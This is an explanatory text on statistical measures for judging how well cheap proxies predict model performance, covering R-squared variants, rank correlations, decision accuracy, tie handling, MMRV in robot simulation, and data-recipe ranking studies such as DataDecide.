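One baseline predicts a new model's score on a task by blending its results on that task with the average of the 55 earlier models, which counts as much as five questions. If earlier models average 60% and the new one gets 14 of 16 right, the prediction is (3 + 14) / (5 + 16) = 81%. With no answers from the task, the prediction is 60%. The multi-ability method beat this baseline on the 112 tasks, and it helped most when there were few answers. When all questions came from the task being predicted, its error was 5.5 points after 16 questions and 3.4 after 128, compared with 8.5 and 4.1 for the baseline.

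Some of the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the target scores, which were each measured on 128 held-out questions. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 128 questions will differ from that rate by about 3.5 points on average, so even a perfect estimate of the rate would have an MAE of about 3.5 points.

The main experiments left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A small check with one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues measured error and cost but not ranking, and an MAE of 6 or 7 points doesn't show how well the method would rank models on a task. If the method misjudges the task's difficulty, its predictions may be off by a similar amount for every model, and the order could still be right.

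## R-squared: how much of the variation the proxy accounts for

R-squared builds the comparison with the mean into the measure itself. It divides the proxy's squared error by the squared error of predicting the average target score for every candidate, then subtracts the result from one:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

As before, yᵢ is a candidate's target score and pᵢ is its prediction, while ȳ is the mean target score. The sum in the denominator measures how widely the candidates' target scores are spread. In the running example, the mean is 54%, and the six models differ from it by 16, 14, 12, −4, −14 and −24 points. The squares of these differences add up to 1,384. P's only errors are −3 for A and +3 for C, and their squares add up to 18, so its R-squared is 1 − 18/1,384 = 0.987. S's squared errors add up to 1,314, nearly as large as the 1,384 in the denominator, so its R-squared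 is only 0.05.

An R-squared of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means that the proxy does no better than always predicting the mean outcome. A proxy that does worse gets a negative value, with no lower limit. Because R-squared compares squared errors, it can make the improvement look larger than it is in points. At 0.75, the RMSE is half what it would be from always predicting the mean, and at 0.5 it is only 29% smaller.

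R-squared has no units, so it can be compared across outcomes measured on different scales (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023, *The out-of-sample R²*). A developer could use it to check whether a proxy predicts a large model's loss better than it predicts the model's benchmark score. MAE doesn't allow that comparison because it is in the units of each outcome.

### Three numbers with one name

Researchers report at least three different numbers as R-squared: one for the raw proxy scores, one after fitting a line to them, and one for held-out candidates. For proxy Q they are −2.51, 0.66 and −0.90.

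Raw R-squared uses the scores without adjustment. Q's scores are 5 to 38 points too low, and the squared errors add up to 4,863. That is 3.51 times the sum of the outcomes' squared deviations from their mean, so R-squared is 1 − 3.51 = −2.51.

Fitted R-squared first converts the scores with the straight line that gives the smallest squared error. The line for Q takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average Q score, 28.5, from each Q score, and 54 from each target score.
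2. Multiply the two differences for each model and add up the products, which gives 244.
3. Square the differences for Q and add them up, which gives 65.5.
4. Divide to get the slope, 244/65.5 = 3.725. The intercept is 54 − 3.725 × 28.5 = −52.2.

The predicted target score is therefore −52.2 + 3.725 × the Q score. The table shows the result for each model, along with the leave-one-out predictions.

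| Candidate | Target | Q | Raw error | Fitted prediction | Error | Held-out prediction | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70 | 35 | −35 | 78.2 | +8.2 | 113.6 | +43.6 |
| B | 68 | 30 | −38 | 59.6 | −8.4 | 57.5 | −10.5 |
| C | 66 | 28 | −38 | 52.1 | −13.9 | 49.3 | −16.7 |
| D | 50 | 27 | −23 | 48.4 | −1.6 | 48.0 | −2.0 |
| E | 40 | 26 | −14 | 44.7 | +4.7 | 46.4 | +6.4 |
| F | 30 | 25 | −5 | 41.0 | +11.0 | 47.0 | +17.0 |
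| Sum of squared errors | | | 4,863 | | 475 | | 2,625 |
| R-squared | | | −2.51 | | 0.66 | | −0.90 |

Fitting the line cuts Q's MAE from 25.5 points to 8.0. The fitted R-squared of 0.66 equals the square of Pearson's r between the Q scores and the target scores, 244²/(65.5 × 1,384). *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) warns that definitions of R-squared agree for lines fitted by least squares but can differ for other predictions. Q's squared correlation is 0.66 whether or not anyone fits the line, so a paper that reports "R² = 0.66" for Q may be describing raw scores that are poor estimates of the target scores until someone converts them with the line.

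Squared correlation ignores direction as well as constant bias and wrong scale. P puts A, B and C in reverse order, so its correlation on those three models is −1, which squares to a perfect 1. Its raw R-squared on them is −1.25. Anyone who reports a squared correlation should therefore also report the sign of r.

### What fitting the line costs

Held-out R-squared measures how well the proxy and the fitted line together predict the target score of a candidate left out of the fit. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) uses an exact shortcut from the 1970s to find the held-out errors without refitting the line for each candidate. It divides each fitted error by 1 − h, where h is the candidate's leverage, or how much its own target score affects its own prediction. With one proxy, h is 1/n plus the squared distance of the candidate's proxy score from the average, divided by the sum of those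 squared distances for all candidates. For A this is 1/6 + 6.5²/65.5 = 0.812. Its error grows from 8.2 points to 8.2/0.188 = 43.6 when it is left out, because a line fitted with A has to pass close to A whatever A's target score is.

| Proxy | Raw | After fitting a line | Held-out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.97 |
| Q | −2.51 | 0.66 | −0.90 |
| S | 0.05 | 0.14 | −1.00 |

Fitting a line raises S from 0.05 to 0.14 on the six models used for the fit but makes it much worse for new models, because estimating a slope and an intercept from so few models adds more error than it removes. The raw scores are already a fair test, since nobody used target scores to produce them.

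The held-out figures in the table are somewhat too low, because the mean they are compared with includes the model being predicted. Hawinkel and colleagues use held-out R-squared to compare how well the proxy and the mean each predict a new case. They therefore estimate the mean's error as the usual sample variance multiplied by (n + 1)/n. This changes Q's figure to −0.35 and S's to −0.43, which are both still worse than having no proxy.

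R-squared equals the squared correlation between predictions and target scores for a fitted line, but Tipton shows that this equality doesn't hold on held-out cases. For Q, the held-out squared correlation is 0.32, which isn't the held-out R-squared, though it would suggest a weak but useful proxy if read that way.

Tipton also derives how strong a relationship must be before a study can expect a held-out R-squared above zero. With six candidates and one proxy, the proxy must account for at least 44% of the variation in the wider population of candidates, even if the proxy scores are arranged as favourably as possible. If the scores are arranged like Q's, where A stands far from the rest, it must account for at least 58%. With 20 candidates in the best arrangement, the minimum is about 15% for one proxy and 34% for a regression that combines five. The formula is approximate and works better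 for larger samples, so the figures for six candidates are rough. They still indicate that a poor held-out result from a handful of candidates may be due to the small sample rather than the proxy.

### A wider spread raises the figure

Suppose the six models were twice as far from their average, with target scores of 86, 82, 78, 46, 26 and 6, and S made the same errors. Its MAE would still be 12.7 points, but the spread would be four times as large (5,536 instead of 1,384), so R-squared would rise from 0.05 to 1 − 1,314/5,536 = 0.76.

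A simulation in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows the same effect with a fitted line. It generates 100 points from one linear rule with random noise, first with the predictor running from 1 to 10 and then from 1 to 2. The mean squared error is 0.65 both times, while R-squared falls from 0.94 to 0.15. *Of Variance Explained* gives the general formula. If the target score is a + b × the proxy score plus noise, v is the variance of the proxy scores and s is the variance of the noise, then

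R² = b²v / (b²v + s).

With b and s fixed, R-squared can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on v alone.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose lecture notes the library's article follows, writes of R-squared that he has "never found a situation where it helped at all." He recommends reporting the prediction error itself. This is right if the goal is to know how far off a score will be, but the size of the error relative to the spread matters for telling candidates apart. S orders 9 of the 15 pairs correctly in the original example and 14 in the widened one.

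R-squared also has to be calculated on candidates like those being compared, since P's value is 0.987 across all six models but −1.25 on A, B and C alone. Differences in the spread of scores also distort comparisons between benchmarks. In the HELM-Lite results, predicting the mean gave an error of 4.9 points on the translation test and 23.4 on MATH. If squared errors follow the same proportions, a proxy that is off by 4.9 points would have an R-squared of 0 on the translation test and about 0.96 on MATH. Reporting the standard deviation of the target scores next to R-squared would let readers see this difference in spread.

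### Curved relationships

Q ranks all six models correctly, but its squared correlation is only 0.66 because the relationship is curved. From F to E, the Q score rises by 1 point and the target score by 10. From B to A, the Q score rises by 5 and the target score by only 2, so no straight line can fit both changes. A curve required only to keep rising could pass through all six points and reach an R-squared of 1. However, this is true for any proxy with a perfect ranking, and it does not show how well the curve would predict a seventh model.

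When the outcome rises with the proxy along a curve, the curvature doesn't affect the ranking of candidates or measures based on order, such as Kendall's tau and decision accuracy. Predicting scores requires modeling the curve, which takes more candidates than fitting a straight line.

R-squared can be high even when the relationship is curved. In another of the library's simulations, the outcome grows roughly with the square of the predictor, and a straight-line fit still has an R-squared of 0.85. The curve is obvious in a scatter plot. Transforming the target score, for instance by taking its logarithm, may straighten the relationship, but the R-squared values before and after can't be compared because they describe variation in different quantities. In the library's example, taking the logarithm made the data fit the assumptions of linear regression better, but R-squared fell from 0.061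 to 0.054.

### Outliers in tests of translation metrics

One unusual candidate can create a high correlation by itself. On A, B and C, P's correlation with the target is −1. Adding F, which scores 30% on both P and the target, raises the correlation to 0.99, although P still ranks the top three in reverse order.

Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual test of automatic metrics, which are proxies for human ratings of translation quality. WMT originally used Spearman's rho to compare each metric's ranking of the candidate translation systems with the human ranking. This penalized metrics heavily for swapping systems of nearly equal quality, so in 2014 WMT switched to Pearson's r, which fixed that problem but made the results sensitive to outliers.

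*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 WMT results. Annotators had rated translations from 0 to 100, typically giving each system 1,500 to 2,500 ratings. The leading metrics had a correlation of about 0.9 with these ratings across all systems, but WMT's organisers had noticed that the correlation sometimes disappeared or turned negative among the four best systems. One explanation was that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

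To test this, Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four or eight systems up the ranking, starting with the worst. The correlations were unstable at every level of quality, with no consistent decline towards the top. One of the metrics, BLEU, counts short word sequences shared with a human translation. For German to English, its correlation with the ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 on those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems. Four systems of similar quality are too few for a meaningful correlation.

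The high correlations across all systems were not trustworthy either. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers with a rule based on medians, because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation that would otherwise be used to detect it:

1. Find the median human score, and each system's distance from it.
2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD).
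3. Divide each system's distance from the median score by the MAD, and remove the system if the result is more than 2.5 in either direction.

For A, B, C and F, the median is 67 and the MAD is 3.0, so the rule removes F, which is 12.5 MADs below the median. Applied to all six models, the rule removes none, because D and E score between F and the other three. The rule uses only the human scores because Mathur and colleagues did not want to discard systems for a large disagreement between the metric and the humans, which may be evidence of a fault in the metric.

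The table gives correlations for two language pairs. YiSi-1 and ESIM use neural networks to compare a translation with a human one, while YiSi-2 compares it with the source text.

| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
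| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English to German, YiSi-2 distinguished a very bad system from the rest but was uninformative about the other 20, even though it had appeared to account for 85% of the variation in human scores (0.92²). BLEU's squared correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.66, revealing a clear gap between it and the neural metrics.

For Gujarati to English, by contrast, the outlier was a poor system that most metrics scored too highly, so removing it hid a real mistake and made the metrics look better. A developer who reported only the 0.82 for YiSi-2 would hide the metric's worst error. A report should include the correlations with and without the outlier, preferably with a scatter plot.

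Mathur and colleagues also checked how well a metric works for deciding between two systems. They tested whether the difference between systems was statistically significant for all 1,362 system pairs across the 2019 language pairs, once using the metric and once using human ratings. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, human raters still judged one system better in half the system pairs. When BLEU differed significantly by up to 3 points, the human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half. Even at 3 to 5 BLEU points, human raters judged the two systems similar in quality in about a quarter of the pairs. Published improvements at the time were typically 1 or 2 points.

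Some of these disagreements may reflect too few human ratings, since the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two systems are equally good. But that can't explain the pairs where human ratings differed clearly and BLEU scores did not. YiSi-1, ESIM and chrF, which compares sequences of characters, all made fewer errors than BLEU. Using several metrics would have prevented only some of these errors, because more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics tested.

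### Current practice in translation

WMT no longer relies on Pearson's r between system averages. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) reports that researchers introduced pairwise accuracy in 2021 and that WMT adopted a refined version, soft pairwise accuracy, as its official system-level measure in 2024. Soft pairwise accuracy gives partial credit based on how closely the metric and the human ratings agree on how strong the evidence is that two systems differ.

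WMT still uses correlation for single passages. For its 2026 test, WMT (2026) collected human scores with three translations of a passage on screen at once. The official measure, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analyses on earlier WMT data, correlates the differences in score between translations of the same passage, so a passage that is hard for every system can't inflate it. Results quoted in Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) show why WMT tests both whole systems and single passages. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the top-ranked official entry, led chrF by only 0.924 to 0.890 on whole systems, but by 0.736 to 0.601 on single passages.

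A newer use of squared correlation is to estimate how many human ratings an automatic metric can save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores to estimate the difference between two systems. The human ratings correct the metric's bias, and the automatic scores reduce the random error. If automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences on the same passages. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%. Squaring removes the correlation's sign, but this does no harm here because the method estimates the direction of the relationship from the human ratings. In tests on WMT data, confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model as the judge, contained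 the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human ratings came close to 95% and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

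## Kendall's tau and decision accuracy: how often pairs are put in the right order

A developer who only needs an order can ignore the size of the scores and count pairs. Suppose candidates i and j have proxy scores pᵢ and pⱼ and target scores yᵢ and yⱼ. The pair is *concordant* if both evaluations put the same candidate ahead, which makes (pᵢ − pⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) positive. It is *discordant* if they put different candidates ahead. There are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n candidates. If C of them are concordant and D are discordant, then

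- decision accuracy = C / N
- Kendall's tau = (C − D) / N

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so D = N − C and

tau = (2C − N) / N = 2 × decision accuracy − 1.

The two measures therefore contain the same information on different scales. Ordering each pair by coin flip would give a decision accuracy of about 50% and a tau of about 0. A fully reversed ranking gives 0% and −1. The six models in the running example form 15 pairs.

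| Proxy | Right | Wrong | Decision accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 12 | 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Q | 15 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| S | 9 | 6 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.43 |

P puts all three pairs among A, B and C in the wrong order. S reverses the order of B, C, D and E, which makes six wrong pairs.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this equals

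rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. P has A third instead of first and C first instead of third, so Σd² is 4 + 4 = 8 and rho is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. For S, Σd² is 20.

Rho squares the distances, so one badly misplaced candidate lowers it more than several slightly misplaced ones. Swapping A with B, C with D, and E with F puts three pairs in the wrong order, as in P. Moving A from first place to fourth also puts three pairs in the wrong order. Tau is 0.6 for both rankings, but rho is 0.83 for the first and 0.66 for the second. However, rho has no simple meaning for decisions, whereas a tau of 0.6 always means that 80% of the pairs are right.

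### What a pair count hides

Neither tau nor rho depends on how far apart the candidates' target scores are. Swapping A and B, which are 2 points apart, lowers either coefficient as much as swapping D and E, which are 10 points apart.

P's three mistakes involve gaps of 2, 2 and 4 points. A developer who chose between the two models in every pair by their P scores would therefore lose 8 points in total, or 0.53 points per pair. S's six mistakes involve gaps of 2, 10, 16, 18, 26 and 28 points, so choosing by S would lose 100 points, or 6.67 per pair. That is more than 12 times the loss from P, with twice as many mistakes. Choosing by coin flip would lose 10 points per pair on average, since the average gap is 20 points and the coin is wrong half the time.

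This average loss requires no data beyond the paired scores, so a study that reports decision accuracy can easily report it too.

### A gap-weighted measure from robotics

Robotics researchers have a standard way of weighting ranking mistakes by their size. They test *policies*, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Testing on real robots is slow, so a simulator often serves as the proxy. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, together with a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). It takes three steps:

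1. For each policy, find the other policies that the simulator ranks wrongly against it.
2. Take the largest gap in real success rate between the policy and any of these, or zero if there are none.
3. Average the results over all policies.

The same calculation works for the running example.

| Candidate | Worst mistake with P (points) | Worst mistake with S (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 0 |
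| B | 2 | 28 |
| C | 4 | 26 |
| D | 0 | 18 |
| E | 0 | 28 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (MMRV) | 1.7 | 16.7 |

Robotics papers write these values as fractions, 0.017 and 0.167. Li and colleagues wanted a measure that gives little weight to swaps between policies of nearly equal quality, because noise in the real tests can easily cause such swaps. Rho doesn't discount them, and Pearson's r is sensitive to curvature in the relationship and unstable when all policies have similar success rates.

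They tested six versions of robot policies on three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The proxy that required the fewest resources was a policy's error in predicting the movements in recorded demonstrations. It had an average MMRV of 0.375 and a Pearson correlation of 0.31. For the best version of SIMPLER, which places real background photographs and object textures in the simulation, the figures were 0.056 and 0.92. With this version, the worst ranking mistake for a typical policy therefore involved a gap of about 6 percentage points.

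MMRV can be insensitive when there are few policies. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared seven versions of the simulator's graphics using three policies. Five of the versions had the same MMRV, 0.087, although the average difference between simulated and real success rates ranged from 20 to 33 points.

MMRV also needs a baseline, because a value such as 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing how widely the real scores are spread. Under the published formula, a tie in the simulator counts as a mistake only for the weaker of the two policies. A simulator that gave every policy the same score would therefore have an MMRV equal to the best real score minus the average real score. In the running example that is 70 − 54 = 16 points, slightly better than the MMRV of S, even though S puts most pairs in the right order.

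Later work on robot simulators shows that MMRV and rho can disagree. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five policies. When the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, such as its lighting, SIMPLER's rho was 0.7 and its MMRV 0.102. When they moved the objects around, rho fell to 0.3, but MMRV improved to 0.056. In the published rankings, SIMPLER had two of the ten pairs wrong in the first case and four in the second. The MMRV values imply that the larger of the two mistakes involved a gap of at least 17 percentage points, and that none of the four involved a gap of more than 14. A developer choosing a policy would probably prefer the four smaller mistakes.

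In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with the real performance of newer general-purpose policies. SIMPLER also can't test robots with wrist cameras. Their method builds a simulated scene from a short video of the real one and briefly trains each policy on simulated data before testing it. Its results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 with real performance over six scenes, and the correlation was never below 0.81. A video-generating model used as a simulator ranked the policies much less reliably, with an MMRV of 0.22. On Libero, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, though some did well and others badly on the real robots.

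Video models have done better in narrower tests. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a video model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy.

Many of these studies report several measures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives Pearson's r, rho, tau, absolute error and MMRV for the same policies. Its MMRV of about 0.002 means any ranking mistakes were between policies with almost the same real success rate. *H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on four tasks and computes r and rho over all 16 combinations, because four methods per task are too few for stable correlations. Pooling tasks this way can inflate the correlations if the tasks differ in difficulty. The paper also reports MMRV to check the ranking within each task.

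### How translation research came to count pairs

Ten years before SIMPLER, translation researchers objected to rho for similar reasons, and WMT replaced it with Pearson's r. In *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2014) acknowledged that r also measures how linear the relationship is, but they expected the metrics to behave almost linearly over such a narrow range of quality. Outliers proved to be the more serious problem, and Mathur and colleagues turned to comparing pairs of systems.

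Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, made decision accuracy their main measure because, they argued, people mostly use automatic metrics to decide which of two systems is better, for example before releasing a new one. They also found that some metrics' scores have different ranges for different languages, so correlating score differences across languages would be misleading. Decision accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of two systems tested on the same sentences.

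Their data came from Microsoft and included 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 system outputs. COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference | 541 of these with weaker evidence (p from 0.001 to 0.05) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% |

The figures imply that COMET agreed with the human ratings on about 70% of the 1,627 pairs without a significant human difference, and BLEU on about 60%. Many of the disagreements may not be mistakes by the metric, since the human ratings could have favored one system by chance. But a developer comparing a new system with a slightly older one will often face such a pair, and COMET's 96.5% would then be much too optimistic.

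The choice of candidates can also favour one kind of proxy. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split human scores into adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). The two scores ordered 26% to 33% of system pairs differently. The systems in WMT's tests differed more in adequacy than in fluency, so the overall human ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. A metric that mostly measures adequacy will do well on such data but may be a poor choice for comparing systems that differ mainly in style.

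### Ties

Average scores for whole systems are rarely exactly equal, but scores for single translations often are. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied WMT data in which experts had marked the errors in each translation. For English to German, 53% of the pairs were tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. The metrics GEMBA, with GPT-4 as the judge, and COMET-22 gave both translations the same score in 70% and 1% of these pairs, respectively.

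When there are ties, tau no longer equals twice decision accuracy minus one, and it has several versions. Deutsch and colleagues compare these versions on six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 scores the translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces all six ties but puts the last two translations in the wrong order. Metric 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it correctly orders the nine pairs whose human scores differ but gives different scores to all six tied pairs. In the table, Tₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, Tₘ the number tied only in the metric, and Tₕₘ the number tied in both.

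| Measure | Formula | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)] | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WMT 2010 | (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| WMT 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| WMT 2014 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with ties | (C + Tₕₘ) / all pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Deutsch and colleagues prefer the last measure, which they proposed, because it gives credit for recognising that two translations are equally good. Leaving out human ties, as the WMT versions do, is reasonable when someone has to pick one of two candidates, because if the two are equally good, either choice is fine. Recognising them matters more when missing a tie could lead someone to replace a working system with one that is no better.

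Ties can also distort an average. Researchers often measure item-level agreement by calculating tau for each source sentence and averaging the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b becomes zero divided by zero, and in practice researchers drop the sentence. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can raise a metric's average tau-b. They rounded the scores from Metric-X, a neural metric, into a few equal ranges. The hardest sentences, whose translations had similar scores, became ties and were dropped, and the average tau-b of the rest rose sharply.

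The same effect influenced real results in WMT's 2022 English–German data, where a metric called MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281, above Metric-X's 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, at 0.296. A study that averages tau over groups should state how many groups it dropped and compare proxies only on groups where all of them have a value.

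Accuracy with ties puts metrics like COMET at a disadvantage, since their scores have many decimal places and almost never match exactly. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with *tie calibration*. They try each observed score difference as a threshold, treat all pairs within it as tied, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The choice of measure changes the ranking of metrics. GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first of 18 under tau-b, sixth under calibrated accuracy, and 15th under the 2010 version of tau, which counts each of GEMBA's ties as a mistake.

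Tie calibration has problems too. It chooses the threshold on the same data it uses for the test. When Deutsch and colleagues applied a threshold from one year's data to another's, it worked well for English–German but poorly for Chinese–English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. The resulting ties also don't form a consistent ranking. In the running example, with a threshold of 3 points, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A still beats C.

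Macháček and Bojar raised a more basic objection in 2014, before tie calibration existed. They considered giving credit for matching ties but decided against it, because a metric that gave every translation the same score would do well without being informative. The results from 2022 suggest that they had a point. Deutsch and colleagues reported such a constant metric as a baseline. It came last, but its 53.4% on the English–German data was only 7.1 points below the best metric's 60.5% after calibration, even though its scores don't depend on the translations. Shayegh and colleagues cite later work that found tie calibration unreliable.

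A simpler rule is usually enough for comparing whole candidates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which tests whether a simulator picks the better of two robot policies, leaves out pairs that tie on the real robot and reports their number separately. It counts a tie in the simulator as a failure because a tie doesn't help anyone choose between the policies.

### DataDecide: ranking training data with small models

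*DataDecide* is the largest public test of decision accuracy for choosing training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 language models, one for every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three random seeds, which set the model's starting values and data order. The recipes came from public collections such as Dolma, C4, FineWeb and DCLM. Some left out one kind of text, such as computer code, while others applied stricter quality filters or mixed two collections in different proportions. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

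The target score of a recipe was the average accuracy of its three 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers then used smaller models to predict which recipe in each of the 300 pairs would score higher. The simplest method ranks the recipes by the scores of small models of a single size. With 150-million-parameter models, it was right for about 80% of pairs (about 60 were wrong), which corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Each of these models needed about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in computation. Partly trained models predicted the better recipe as well as smaller, fully trained models that had used the same computation.

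Ranking at one size can't predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. Scaling laws could do so in principle, since they follow each recipe's trend over several sizes. The researchers' standard method first fits a curve for each recipe,

loss = a / Kᵇ + c,

where K is the computation used in training. A second, S-shaped curve then converts the predicted loss into benchmark accuracy. The recipe with the higher predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters wins.

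Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach. For the same amount of computation, the best only matched the decision accuracy of ranking at a single size. The standard version's predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, and the most accurate version's by 2.6. Such errors may be acceptable for forecasting a score, but they are large enough to reverse the order of two similar recipes. Part of the disadvantage is the extra computation, since a scaling law needs models of at least three sizes for every recipe. The study doesn't rule out better scaling laws. The trends of different recipes crossed often, although random variation made real crossings hard to identify.

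The benchmarks differed greatly in how easy they were to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, even the smallest models gave useful predictions. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, required much more computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the only predictors that beat chance were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. Variation between repeated training runs and the spread of scores across recipes explain part of the difference. MMLU scores varied little between runs, and ARC Easy scores differed widely across recipes.

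Scoring the small model differently can also help. A small model solves almost no programming problems, so every recipe scores close to zero. The researchers instead measured the average probability the model gave to the correct solution. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks unless they also changed the target to the probability of the correct answer. Changing the target makes prediction easier, but the result is useful only to a developer who cares about that probability.

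For plain accuracy on all ten benchmarks, a team that follows a 150-million-parameter model will pick the worse of two recipes about one time in five. Decision accuracy doesn't show whether those mistakes are between nearly equal recipes, as P's are, or between recipes that differ greatly, as most of S's are. The results come from models of at most 1 billion parameters, all trained at a single ratio of text to model size.

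### Statistics from expert solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of measuring probabilities. They give the candidate model a complete solution written by an expert, which in their experiments is a stronger language model. At each token, they measure how well the candidate predicts the next one, for example by checking whether the expert's token is among its five most likely choices. A model that can't solve the problem may still predict many steps of a correct solution. They use ten such measures and average each over the tokens with eight different weightings, which gives 80 statistics. The method takes little compute because the candidate doesn't have to generate any text.

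The first test ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The researchers repeatedly held out two benchmarks and used the other four to learn weights for the 80 statistics. They fitted the weights on pairs of models, aiming to give the better model in each pair the higher total. On the held-out benchmarks, the average rho was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on ordinary web text and 0.54 for the best single statistic, chosen in the same way.

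This is strong evidence for new benchmarks but weaker evidence for new models, because the weights were set using scores that a random 60% of the 18 models got on other benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues also tested single statistics on the *DataDecide* recipes. The best one had a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's computation. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. But the researchers chose the best of the 80 statistics using these same 25 recipes, so its accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. They also note that no statistic was best in every setting, which makes it harder for a developer to choose one in advance.

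### What a ranking leaves open

A rank correlation doesn't show how well any candidate will do. Q has a perfect tau, although its scores are far too low. The weighted total in Patel and colleagues' first test isn't in percentage points, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a pass mark.

They therefore tested score prediction separately. Using early versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, they fitted curves from their statistics to benchmark accuracy, then predicted the accuracy of the final model, which had about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when predicting from loss and 5.5 when predicting from the amount of training. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and its error on one benchmark was 6.9 points. The test used a single model, so it doesn't show how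 accurately the method would predict the scores of the 18 models in the ranking test.

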